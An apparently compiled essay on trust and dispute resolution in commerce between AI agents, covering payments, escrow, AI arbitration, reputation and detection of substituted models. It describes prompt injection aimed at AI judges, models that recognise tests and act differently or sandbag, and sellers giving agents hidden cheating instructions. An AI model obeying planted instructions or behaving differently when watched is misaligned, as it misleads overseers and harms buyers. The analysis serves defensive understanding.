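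Even a plain blockchain payment can cost more than the data. The payments that Ling and colleagues traced on Base incurred about $355,583 in network fees, or $0.0026 each, which the facilitators paid. An ERC-8183 job normally takes at least five transactions. At the same fee, five transactions would cost $0.013, more than six times the price of the data, not counting the cost of evaluation.

The buyer can protect itself more cheaply by paying for one request at a time and buying again only if the answer arrives. If the seller earns a profit of $0.0005 on each request it answers, taking the payment and sending nothing brings in an extra $0.0015. That equals the profit on three more requests, so the seller has good reason to deliver to a buyer who needs thousands. This requires no public record or third party, because a cheated buyer can stop buying from the seller.

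Buyers and sellers can avoid paying network fees on every request by using a payment channel. The buyer locks $2 in a program and, after each answer, signs a message with the new total it owes. The seller submits only the last message. If opening and closing the channel each cost as much as an ordinary payment, the cost averages about $0.000005 per request over 1,000 requests. The seller risks losing payment for only one answer at a time.

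Two proposals automate more of the exchange. *A402* combines payment channels with protected hardware so that a payment becomes final only if the service runs correctly and the result arrives. In *TrustedARI* (2026), the client deposits the most a job might cost, a cryptographic proof of the billing data determines the fee, and the program refunds the rest. This proof stops a seller from inflating the bill but does not show that the service was good.

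Small payments limit losses only as far as the buyer can check each answer. At one request every ten seconds, false data that takes a week to discover costs the buyer about $121. If the buyer compared a random 1% of answers with those of an independent seller, a false feed would last about 100 requests on average, and the buyer would lose only about $0.20 in payments. The greater danger is that the agent acts on a false exchange rate and loses thousands of dollars in a trade, because small payments do not limit that loss.

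A seller can also cheat many buyers out of small amounts. If it takes one payment of $0.002 from each of 100,000 buyers, it collects $200, but no buyer has lost enough to complain. It may then return to the same buyers under new names. Buyers should therefore set one spending limit for all untested sellers together. A limit of $1 a day would allow at most 500 failed purchases a day, whether from 500 cheats or from one cheat with 500 keys.

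### The price and power of intermediaries

An intermediary that everyone needs can charge high fees and refuse service. The card fee on a $200 job would be $6.10, and a shop that loses access to card payments may lose most of its customers.

Supporters of open protocols reply that anyone can compete with an intermediary whose rules and software are public. API Evangelist's *x402* reports that Coinbase contributed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Developers may also copy the ERC-8183 code freely and charge less. Xu goes further and argues that a smart contract can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court, so agents would need no human intermediary.

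Open rules do not prevent concentration, however. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, but one dominated. A competing escrow service also has to persuade clients and providers to switch, and they may prefer a service that evaluators already use.

Calling the intermediary a program can also hide the people who control it. In the example code for ERC-8183, an administrator can raise the combined fees to 100% of a payment, even after the client has paid in, because the program calculates the fees only on completion. An administrator can also replace the code. Clients therefore have to trust the administrator with their money, much as merchants trusted a bank. Removing the administrator's powers would solve this, but then nobody could repair a flaw in the code.

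Lower fees can also make an intermediary less trustworthy, because the prospect of future income helps keep it honest. If competition cut the fee in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, the escrow service would have to expect about 19 years of further business, instead of almost two, before it would earn more by staying honest than by taking the money it held. A low-fee intermediary therefore needs another safeguard, such as capital that a court can seize or a program that prevents it from taking the money.

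## Arbitration and private judges

An escrow program can hold $200 until a research report arrives, but somebody has to judge whether the report was worth paying for. In arbitration, both sides usually choose the judge before a dispute arises.

A judgment still has to be carried out. The loser may pay voluntarily, a court may seize the loser's property, or an escrow program may release what it holds. A judge at a medieval fair often had to rely on the loser to pay, because he could not compel a cloth dealer who had already gone home to another country.

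### A judge with no power to collect

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed why such a judge could still be useful. In their model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can see how a stranger treated earlier partners. Without a judge, everyone cheats. They then add a judge who keeps records but has no police, and each trade follows these steps:

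1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim who asked in step 1 can appeal to the judge, at a further cost.
4. The judge, who never makes mistakes in the basic model, orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge permanently records the unpaid judgment.

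Traders deal honestly only if both have asked the judge about each other's record and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise each tries to cheat the other, so in practice they don't trade.

This rule gives traders a reason to pay for the query. A trader who doesn't pay loses the right to appeal. They also lose the trade, because their partner can see whether they made the query. Without the rule, traders would leave the checking to others, since refusing to deal with a cheat mainly protects the cheat's future partners.

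A victim appeals if the damages exceed the cost of appealing. The victim only wants the money, but the judge also learns about the fraud from the appeal.

The loser pays because nobody will trade with someone who has an unpaid judgment. In the earlier example, cheating brings in an extra 10 and future trade is worth 19. If a query costs 0.1, the value of future trade falls to 19 × 0.9, or 17.1. The judge can therefore order any payment between 10 and 17.1, as long as it covers the victim's cost of appealing. A payment below 10 would leave cheating profitable, and the loser would refuse to pay more than 17.1.

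The system can also work when costs are high. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times the profit of an honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, and half of what the loser pays is lost to transfer costs. The loser pays 6 and the victim receives 3, just enough to cover the cost of complaining. Honesty is still worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.9.

In the model, the threat of an appeal is enough to prevent fraud, so traders pay only for queries. The judge needs to tell them only whether a partner owes unpaid damages, and a cheat who has paid is back in good standing.

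Emily Kadens and other historians doubt that medieval merchants had a uniform private law. Edwards and Ogilvie's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired the model. The model's logic doesn't depend on this history, because it follows from what traders gain and lose, and its judge could be a town official. But the fairs do not prove that private judges are enough.

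A private judge is useful only if the loser wants to trade again or somebody already holds the loser's money. The judge must also understand the evidence, refuse bribes, and charge less than the dispute is worth.

### Judges and protocols for agents

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a century-old non-profit, opened its AI Arbitrator to users in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) explains that both parties must agree to use it. The software summarises their submissions, lets them comment on the summary, and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then revises the draft and signs it. The AAA expects a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75.

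The service accepts claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026. The service was built for disputes between builders and their customers, not between software agents.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the company Integra Ledger announced the Legal Context Protocol for AI agents in June, in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A seller puts a file at a fixed address on its website, where any agent can find the seller's terms and how to resolve a dispute. A digital fingerprint identifies the exact terms that applied to a sale. The protocol does not decide cases itself. Four Pillars, a research firm, notes that the protocol sends disputes back to the human legal system instead of settling them on a blockchain.

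Two Internet-Drafts go further. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the body that sets technical standards for the internet, and drafts expire after six months. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes panels of judges who decide what happens to money in escrow. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) proposes a common format for complaints, evidence and awards.

Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, has announced a plan for its Arc blockchain in which AI jurors or arbitrators would review disputed work alongside human arbitrators (EconoTimes, *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*). Circle's chief executive did not describe it as a working service.

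| System | Status | Who decides | What a decision can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Open since November 2025 | AI drafts, a human signs | Bind the parties, with courts to enforce it |
| Legal Context Protocol | Published in June 2026 | Whoever the terms name | Depends on the terms |
| ADRP | Draft, September 2026 | AI panel up to $1,000, human panel above | Release, refund or split money in escrow |
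| Agentic Dispute Protocol | Draft, expired in April 2026 | AI, humans or both | Order damages, which a program may collect |
| Circle's project | Announced in October 2026 | AI and humans | Release or withhold payment |

### Will the loser pay?

The threat of being listed for an unpaid judgment works only if the loser can't escape the listing by changing names. Suppose a cheat can take a new name and still earn 0.8 per trade. By refusing to pay, the cheat then loses only 19 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 1.9. The cheat will ignore any larger award, but an award below 10 does not deter the fraud. The judge's list therefore has the same weakness as any other record when agents can easily change names.

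Where names are hard to replace, agents can follow the model more faithfully than merchants could, because software can refuse to trade without first making a query. The query fee still has to be small compared with the profit on the trade. An agent that buys exchange rates at $0.002 each cannot pay a cent for every query, but it could query once and rely on the answer for the next 1,000 requests.

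A marketplace could also check the list when it admits an agent. Milgrom and colleagues think the Champagne fairs worked this way. Merchants had to be in good standing to enter, so those inside didn't have to ask about each other's standing.

"The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade" acknowledges that its model covers only one trading centre. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and still be allowed to trade in Champagne. Agent marketplaces could close this gap by enforcing each other's bans, but their operators may not want to turn away a paying customer over a dispute that arose elsewhere.

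### Evidence a judge can read

Agents can sign every message and log every step, so a judge may have a more complete record than any medieval court did. This helps most when the parties disagree about something measurable. Kotecha gives the example of a service that promised to respond within 200 milliseconds. If the logs show it was slower, an expert only has to apply the damages formula in the contract.

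A signature shows who produced a log, not whether the log is true. The two sides may also have kept different records of what they agreed. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* points out that people leave drafts and messages behind, and can usually explain later what they understood. Agents making millions of trades a day may leave only partial or inconsistent records. An instance that has stopped running cannot testify, and a new instance with the same instructions may give a different account.

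The Legal Context Protocol preserves the terms that AI agents accept, which would settle some of these disagreements. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), it also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The American Arbitration Association itself cautions in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol does not solve the problem of model mistakes or settle questions about an agent's authority.

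Stone distinguishes proving what an agent did from proving that it did what the customer wanted. In ADRP, a program settles disputes about broken signatures, expired permissions or actions outside the agent's instructions, and judges handle complaints about quality or unclear instructions.

In the draft's example, a business tells its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but the agent books one in Portland, Maine. The signed record correctly shows every step the agent took, but it does not settle the dispute. The panel partly blames the vague instructions, so it returns $175 to the business and gives the seller $75. The business also loses half of its $25 filing fee.

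ADRP would prevent some of these disputes by having buyers write tests in advance, such as a check that the address is in Oregon. But a buyer who thought of that test would probably have mentioned Oregon in the instructions. Better logs would help establish what happened, but they would not resolve disputes over unclear specifications, which Stone reports made up about 40% of cases at Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service.

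The draft's deadlines are also a problem. A buyer has 72 hours to complain in the tier with AI judges and 14 days in the tier with human judges, so a buyer who takes three weeks to discover that a seller's data is false can no longer complain in either tier.

### A one-dollar dispute

A single arbitrator on a fixed fee typically decides small construction cases, according to *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* (Evenchik, Brauer and Martin, 2025). Akin Gump reports that trials of the AI Arbitrator showed savings of 35% or more. If the arbitrator's fee were $600, for two hours' work at $300 an hour, and the savings applied to all of it, a case would cost $390 or less.

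Vaughn (2026), in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, reports that Internet Court, a blockchain service that uses 1,001 AI validators, costs under $1.50 per case. Vaughn does not explain what this price covers, so it is only a rough guide.

| Method | Assumed cost | Share of a $25,000 claim | Share of a $200 claim | Share of a $1 claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human arbitrator | $600 | 2.4% | 300% | 60,000% |
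| AI draft with human review | $390 | 1.6% | 195% | 39,000% |
| Automated ruling | $1.50 | 0.006% | 0.75% | 150% |

A human arbitrator is worth the fee for a builder with a $25,000 claim, but not for a client who received a bad $200 report. An automated ruling is cheap enough for the $200 dispute, but still too expensive for a one-dollar dispute.

ADRP has a similar floor. The filing fee for an AI panel is 10% of the price, with a minimum of $1, and the buyer gets it back only by winning. If losing forfeits the whole fee, filing over a one-dollar purchase is worthwhile only if the buyer's chance of winning is above one half. The judges also receive at least $0.50 from the losing side's escrow. If the buyer wins, the seller may have nothing in escrow, and the draft does not explain who would pay the judges.

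The principal's time may cost even more. ADRP lets an agent flag a problem, but only the principal or their appointee can file a complaint. If an employee costs $60 an hour, one minute of their time uses up the whole dollar.

In the model of Milgrom and colleagues, the judge could make small complaints worth filing by awarding more than the victim lost. If a ruling costs $1.50, an award of $3 makes it worth filing a complaint over a $1 loss. ADRP's judges cannot do this because they can only divide the money in escrow.

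Buyers could share the cost of a ruling instead. If 1,000 buyers each paid the same seller $1 for the same false data, one $600 ruling would cost each of them $0.60. A marketplace could also judge a random 1% of complaints, which would cost an average of 1.5 cents per complaint at $1.50 per ruling. To deter a fraud worth $1, the marketplace would have to fine the seller more than $100 for each ruling against it, and the seller would need a bond large enough to cover the fine.

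Agents will also use judges more often than the traders in the model, who never appeal because nobody cheats. Agents may need a ruling even when there is no fraud, as in the hotel example. As long as they make honest mistakes, somebody has to pay for the rulings as well as the queries.

### Judges who can be bought or fooled

Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. The trader should refuse, because a trader who pays once can expect the same demand every time. By refusing, the trader loses one trade and the judge loses a fee. The judge therefore gains nothing from the threat, even if the trader cannot warn anyone else.

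A trader with an unpaid judgment may pay the judge to hide it, and this kind of bribery is hard to prevent. Agents have better tools against it than merchants had. If judges publish signed awards on a public ledger, no judge can quietly remove one later. But a bribed judge could still decide the case wrongly.

An AI judge may have no use for money, but the company that runs the judge does, and that company can change the judge's instructions. SwarmSync, the company behind ADRP, would choose the pool of judges, and a random draw would assign them to cases. The draw stops a party from picking a friendly judge, at least on the first try. However, a buyer who withdraws before the evidence stage gets back 75% of the filing fee and already knows who the judges are. If the buyer can file again, each new draw would cost 25 cents on a small claim.

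A judge can also favour one side without being bribed if it runs on the same model as that side's agent. A judge built on the booking agent's model might also take "Portland" to mean Portland, Maine, and find the mistake reasonable. Stone recommends choosing judges from different model providers, mainly to make collusion harder. The draft has no rule that keeps a party's own model off the panel, and such a rule would require the parties to truthfully disclose which models they use.

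Sharing a model with the judge also lets a party rehearse. Suppose a seller wants to put a manipulative passage in its submission, such as a hidden instruction to rule for the seller. If each draft has a 10% chance of working, a seller who tries 50 drafts on its own copy of the model has a 99.5% chance of finding one that works. The AAA's Resolution Simulator already allows a milder form of rehearsal. According to the National Law Review, it uses the AI Arbitrator's logic to give one side a confidential preview of a decision. Lawyers can use it to find weak arguments, but they could also use it to learn which wording makes a favorable decision more likely.

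Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If a trick has a 10% chance of fooling each of five independent judges, it has less than a 1% chance of fooling a majority of them. If all five run on the same model and react in the same way, the chance is still 10%. Even 1,001 validators that share a model may be little safer than a single validator.

Showing each submission to the other side would help, because the opponent has a strong incentive to look for hidden text. Judges could also rule against a party that tries to manipulate them, which would make rehearsing risky.

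For large sums, the obvious safeguard is an appeal to a human. If the arbitrator charges $600 and corrects a wrong ruling 90% of the time, an appeal is worth the fee only for sums above about $667. If the loser of the appeal pays the fee, a wronged party expects to pay $60, so an appeal is worthwhile for sums above about $67, assuming the other side can be made to pay. ADRP instead sends disputes over $1,000 straight to human judges, while appeals in smaller disputes go to a larger panel that may again consist of AI judges. A cheat who had found a trick that works on the AI judges would keep every sale below $1,000, so the limit should apply to a principal's total sales rather than to each sale.

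The value of human review also depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. An arbitrator who approves 50 AI drafts a day will probably miss what a party has hidden in one of them.

### Awards against people and rulings over escrow

When an arbitrator rules against an identified principal, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, lets winners do this in most countries. The court can then seize money that was never in escrow. This matters when the loss is much larger than the price, as when an agent pays $0.002 for a false exchange rate and loses $5,000 in a trade.

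The winner must first know whom to pursue, and current protocols do not establish this, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The principal must also have agreed to arbitration, so ADRP has each principal sign an agreement naming the pool of judges and the governing law before its agents start trading. Stone does not promise that courts will accept it, and limits the first version to businesses in the United States.

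Courts may also refuse to enforce an award if a machine made the decision. Akin Gump warns that the losing party could argue that an AI-drafted award was not "made by arbitrators", as the New York Convention requires, or that it violates public policy. The law professor Amy Schmitz calls enforcement under US federal law questionable if no human signs the award, in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In January 2026, the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

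Using AI in arbitration can go wrong even when a human signs the award. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the complaint came too late, but all the legal authorities he relied on were fictitious. The court concluded that he had delegated his decision to AI, set the award aside and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

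The Quebec Superior Court objected that the parties had chosen a particular person to decide, and he had not done so. It did not object to the result. An arbitrator's legal error would not have been enough to overturn the award, and a higher court had already upheld a similar deadline in another case. The judge added that using AI is not in itself a reason to annul an award, and that an award might stand if the AI played a minor part.

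This reasoning is less of a threat to the AAA's service than to an arbitrator who uses a chatbot without telling anyone, because the service's users agree in advance that software will draft the award.

American courts might have decided differently. David Horton, another law professor whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award. Small cases may not get a hearing in federal court. A consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with the games company Valve, but a federal court dismissed the case in December 2025, partly because the sum in dispute was below $75,000.

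A ruling over money held in escrow avoids all these obstacles. The judge signs a decision and the program moves the money, so nobody has to know who owns either agent or go to court. This is the only kind of enforcement that is fast and cheap enough for most purchases by agents.

It is also much weaker. A client who loses $5,000 by relying on a bad $200 report can get back at most $200, and gets nothing if the program has already paid the seller. A wrong ruling is hard to undo. The care provider in Quebec could start again against the same health body, but by the time a buyer proves that a seller manipulated the judge, the money may have gone to an anonymous key.

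Marketplaces could strengthen escrow rulings by adding a bond, so that judges could award more than the price of the sale. They could also adopt the last step of Milgrom and colleagues' model. A judge would order the seller to pay the rest of the client's loss, and every participating escrow service would refuse to serve the seller's principal until it had paid. This would not require a court, as long as the services could recognise the principal.

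## Fast interaction and counterparts that cannot be inspected

Merchants often waited weeks or months between deals, which gave letters about a cheat time to arrive. They could also expect the cheat to be much the same man a year later. An AI agent may make thousands more sales before even the quickest ruling on a disputed one, and the software behind its name can change between two sales.

### What faster trade does to honesty

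One clear advantage of speed is that future profit arrives sooner. Suppose a trader values profit a month away 5% less than profit today. With one trade a month, *D* is 0.95 and future trade is worth 19 times the profit on a single trade, as in the earlier example. With one trade a day, it is worth about 584 times that profit, so a fraud that brings in an extra 10 looks like a poor bargain.

This assumes that others learn of a fraud before the next trade and can be sure it was one. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes to a partnership: a lower interest rate, a shorter wait before partners can change their behaviour, and faster reports of results. All three have the same effect if partners can see each other's conduct perfectly. If they see only imperfect signs of it, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the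 other two changes harm it when interest rates are already low.

The reason is partly statistical, since a buyer who reacts quickly has very little evidence to go on. Suppose 10% of a data seller's answers are wrong even when it does its best, and 20% are wrong when it cuts corners. A buyer who drops the seller after one wrong answer will drop an honest seller after ten answers on average. A buyer who waits for 100 answers, and drops the seller only if more than 15 are wrong, loses 4% of honest sellers and catches 87% of those that cut corners.

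Late reports also keep a seller careful for longer. A seller that knows only five of its first 90 answers were wrong can be careless with the last ten without risk, but one that learns the total only at the end has to be careful throughout. An agent marketplace could publish ratings in weekly batches for this reason, although a seller that can check its own answers will know the total anyway.

Cooperation also depends on the kind of news that arrives. In the model, partners who interact very fast can sustain some cooperation if bad conduct shows up as occasional bad events, such as complaints, but not if good conduct shows up only as occasional good events, such as praise. Hardly any seller receives praise in a given second, so buyers can learn almost nothing from a second without it.

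Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a general limit on what rewards and punishments can achieve. In any stable arrangement,

average gain from cheating ≤ √(*D* / (1 − *D*) × detectability × variance of profit)

Detectability measures how much cheating changes what others observe. For the data seller, it is about 0.11 if buyers check every answer and 0.0011 if they check one in 100. Faster trade helps only if buyers also make more checks. If the seller makes 100 times as many trades a day while buyers make the same number of checks, *D* / (1 − *D*) grows about a hundredfold, but detectability per trade falls a hundredfold, so the limit stays the same.

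### How fast news travels and names return

A simpler calculation ignores discounting altogether. Suppose a trader makes *n* trades a day. If it cheats, it gains *g* extra on each trade for a time *L*, until others find out. It then earns nothing for a time *R* while it rebuilds a name. Cheating brings in *n* × *g* × *L* and costs *n* × *h* × *R*, so honesty pays when

*R* ≥ *L* × *g* / *h*

The number of trades cancels out. With *g* / *h* at 10, rebuilding has to take ten times as long as detection:

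| How others find out | Delay *L* | Rebuilding time *R* needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software notices that nothing arrived | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Data turns out to be false | 3 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Letters travel by ship | 2 months | 20 months |

Whether reputation deters cheating depends on how fast news travels compared with how fast a cheat can replace its name. Merchants could tolerate slow letters because a new reputation took years to earn, often through an apprenticeship. Agents get news much faster, but they may be able to replace a name even faster. A principal with a spare name and a history forged for less than a cent per review might be trading again within a second. Buyers would then have to detect the fraud within a tenth of a second.

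The pace of trade cancels out only if the cheat trades no faster than usual while cheating. Suppose a principal starts 100 copies for the minute before anyone notices, and they all find customers. Together they take 100 × 11, or 1,100 times what honest trade would have earned in that minute. The rebuilding time then has to be 1,099 minutes, or more than 18 hours, instead of ten minutes.

A seller that makes 1,000 trades a second can commit 60,000 frauds in a minute. Even if the frauds leave the seller worse off over the next ten minutes, that does not offset the victims' losses.

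### Caps, delays and pauses

A cap on how much unchecked business an agent can do would stop such a surge. If the cap equals the agent's normal volume, ten minutes of rebuilding is enough again. A tighter cap limits the damage but does not make honesty more attractive, because halving the permitted volume halves both what a cheat can take and the honest profit it would lose later. To improve the incentive, buyers have to check the work sooner. The cap has to cover all untested sellers together, like the spending limit on small data requests.

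*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that tasks with irreversible effects, such as executing a financial trade or deleting a database, require stricter limits on liability and authority than drafting an email. An agent could therefore be free to draft emails but have a low limit on trades.

A marketplace can take away the gain from fraud by holding each payment for longer than buyers need to discover the fraud, so that the cheat never receives the money. With capital at 10% a year, a three-week hold costs an honest seller about 0.6% of the price. A seller with a wide margin can easily afford that, but it could wipe out the profit of one that earns half a percent.

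Circuit breakers stop all trade when something looks wrong. The best-known case for them is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on US shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

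In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The price then stabilised and began to recover. Some individual shares, which had no such pause, traded at a cent or at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

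The selling program followed its instructions, so a threat of lost business would not have prevented the crash. The program also treated high trading volume as a sign of many willing buyers, although much of that volume came from machines passing the same contracts around. An agent that judges a seller by its number of sales could make the same mistake.

Agent markets lack two things that limited the damage in 2010. A single exchange could pause the futures market, whereas agents trade across many websites and blockchains that nobody can pause all at once. The exchanges could also cancel trades, but nobody can reverse a settled x402 payment. A principal can still give its own agents a circuit breaker, such as one that stops all purchases when spending reaches five times the usual hourly amount. Purchases should resume only after some check, because a rival might trigger the breaker on purpose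 to keep the agent out of the market.

### What is new about not seeing inside

Merchants could not read a trader's mind, so they relied on his past conduct because he was still the same man. An AI agent's owner, however, can replace the model behind its name without telling anyone. The agent may also follow instructions that its trading partners never see, or recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

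A model's name does not reliably identify the underlying model, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Answers given under one name can also come from two models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safeguards flagged a request to the earlier Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators who read only the answers could miss it.

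### Catching a substituted model

A seller who charges for an expensive model can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested ways to detect this from the outside in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell a model from a compressed version of itself; they were right only about half the time. Asking a model for its name also failed, because the seller can instruct it to give a different one.

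A dishonest seller can also avoid detection by using the cheap model for only some requests, so that the difference is lost in ordinary variation. In one experiment, a statistical comparison did no better than chance when a compressed version supplied 20% of the answers. The seller can also watch for well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Some sellers seem to cheat. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They tested 24 offers from three popular services, and 11 failed a check of the model's fingerprint, its characteristic pattern of answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when accessed through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

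A fingerprint that matches another model is strong evidence of substitution but not proof, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not test. They also warn that a service that passes once may change its model the next day. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services the study identified, and four of the 17 had already closed, so such sellers have little to lose by cheating.

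Detection has improved since. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for a substituted model while allowing for the different settings that honest providers use. Those settings shift all of a model's answers in a similar way, while a substitute produces individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The test adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the answers that still look unlikely.

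With 200 requests, the test usually caught a seller who answered 10% of them with a substitute model. It succeeded at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never caught the substitute, an earlier release of the claimed model, even with 400 requests. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. However, the auditor needs its own copy of the claimed model, so the test can't be used for models that developers don't release for download.

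False alarms matter if buyers exclude any seller that fails the audit. The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 honest services in the test was 6.9%. If that rate applied to every honest seller and 50 of 1,000 sellers were cheating, the audit would accuse about 66 honest sellers and at most 50 dishonest ones. A second audit may not clear an honest seller, because the unusual settings that caused the first alarm will still be there.

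Text is also becoming less useful for identifying models as agents do more and write less. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest agent providers. Its method instead identifies a model by the tools the model chooses in set situations, such as whether it searches the web or opens a file. The method told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested. It still needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and a seller who recognised the set situations could send only those to the real model.

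Even imperfect audits can deter substitution if the gain from it is small. Suppose a seller earns 1 per request and saves 5 whenever it uses the cheap model, which it does for one request in ten. Its extra gain averages 0.5 per request. A weekly audit with a 69% chance of detecting the substitution takes about 1.4 weeks on average to catch the seller, so honesty is more profitable if rebuilding a reputation takes at least five days. The audit would therefore deter an established company, which would need far longer to rebuild, but might not deter an anonymous reseller that could do so in an afternoon.

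### Hidden instructions and suspected tests

A buyer who knows which model a seller is using still doesn't know what instructions the seller gave it. The seller could tell a genuine, well-behaved model to use an unreliable source whenever the buyer seems unlikely to check. If this affects one request in 1,000, an auditor who makes 200 random requests has an 82% chance of missing it.

A model can also adjust its behaviour without being told to. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately performed worse on tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the model's awareness of tests significant and noted that the model did not always put it into words.

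*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used tools that read a model's internal activity to find cases where it treated a situation as a test and let this influence an important choice. They found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that the finding affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company hardly estimates how the suspicion of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

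These were safety audits rather than sales, so the figures do not show that Mythos 5.2 would cheat a customer. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test would be a good trading partner, but a buyer cannot assume that an agent that passed a safety audit will act the same way in an ordinary sale.

Buyers can avoid this problem by using real purchases as tests. An auditor can order from an ordinary account, pay the normal price and check the result afterwards, which gives the model and its owner few signs that the sale is a test. At $0.002 per request, an auditor can afford thousands of purchases. If the agent behaves well in every sale because it suspects a test, buyers still benefit. The method is less practical for large jobs, since a hidden test of a $200 report costs $200.

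### Proof of what is running

Software also allows forms of inspection that no merchant had. An attestation is a signed technical statement of what software or hardware is running at the other end. With a chip that supports it, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The chip loads the program and the model into a protected area, which the machine's owner cannot alter.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key from the manufacturer.
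3. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published one.
4. The buyer sends its request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the seller cannot answer it from another machine.

This protection has little effect on speed. In a test by Cai and colleagues with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first word of an answer from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

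The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. The seller must also agree to use such chips, and somebody has to publish fingerprints that buyers can rely on. The attestation covers the agent's instructions only if the chip measures them. A seller who wants to keep the instructions secret could show them to an auditor, who would publish their fingerprint if they contain no order to cheat.

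A proof of computation lets the buyer check which model produced an answer without relying on the chip or seeing the model. The seller publishes a fingerprint of its model and sends each answer with a mathematical proof that this model produced it from the buyer's request. Cai and colleagues find that such proofs still require far too much extra computation to be practical for large models, whereas protected hardware is usable now.

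Another option is to have someone else repeat the work and forfeit a stake if their report is false. The ERC-8004 registry that had not yet opened in May 2026 is meant to record such checks, along with proofs and attestations, according to Xiong and colleagues. Repeating the work is also difficult. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and the answers never matched exactly. A checker has to allow for such differences, so a cheat whose answers stay within that allowance can escape detection.

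### Agents that read each other's code

Traders can also use programs to make promises that depend on each other's code. Hadfield and Koh describe program equilibrium, an idea Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Suppose two traders will meet only once, and each sends a program to act for it. Each program can read the other before acting and follows a simple rule: be honest if the two programs are identical, and otherwise cheat.

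With the payoffs in Friedman and Resnick's game, two such programs are honest and earn 1 each. If one trader instead sends a program that cheats, hoping to earn 2, the other program detects the difference and cheats as well, so both earn 0. Neither trader can do better by changing its program, even though they will never meet again and nobody keeps a record. The honesty condition cannot hold here because *D* is zero.

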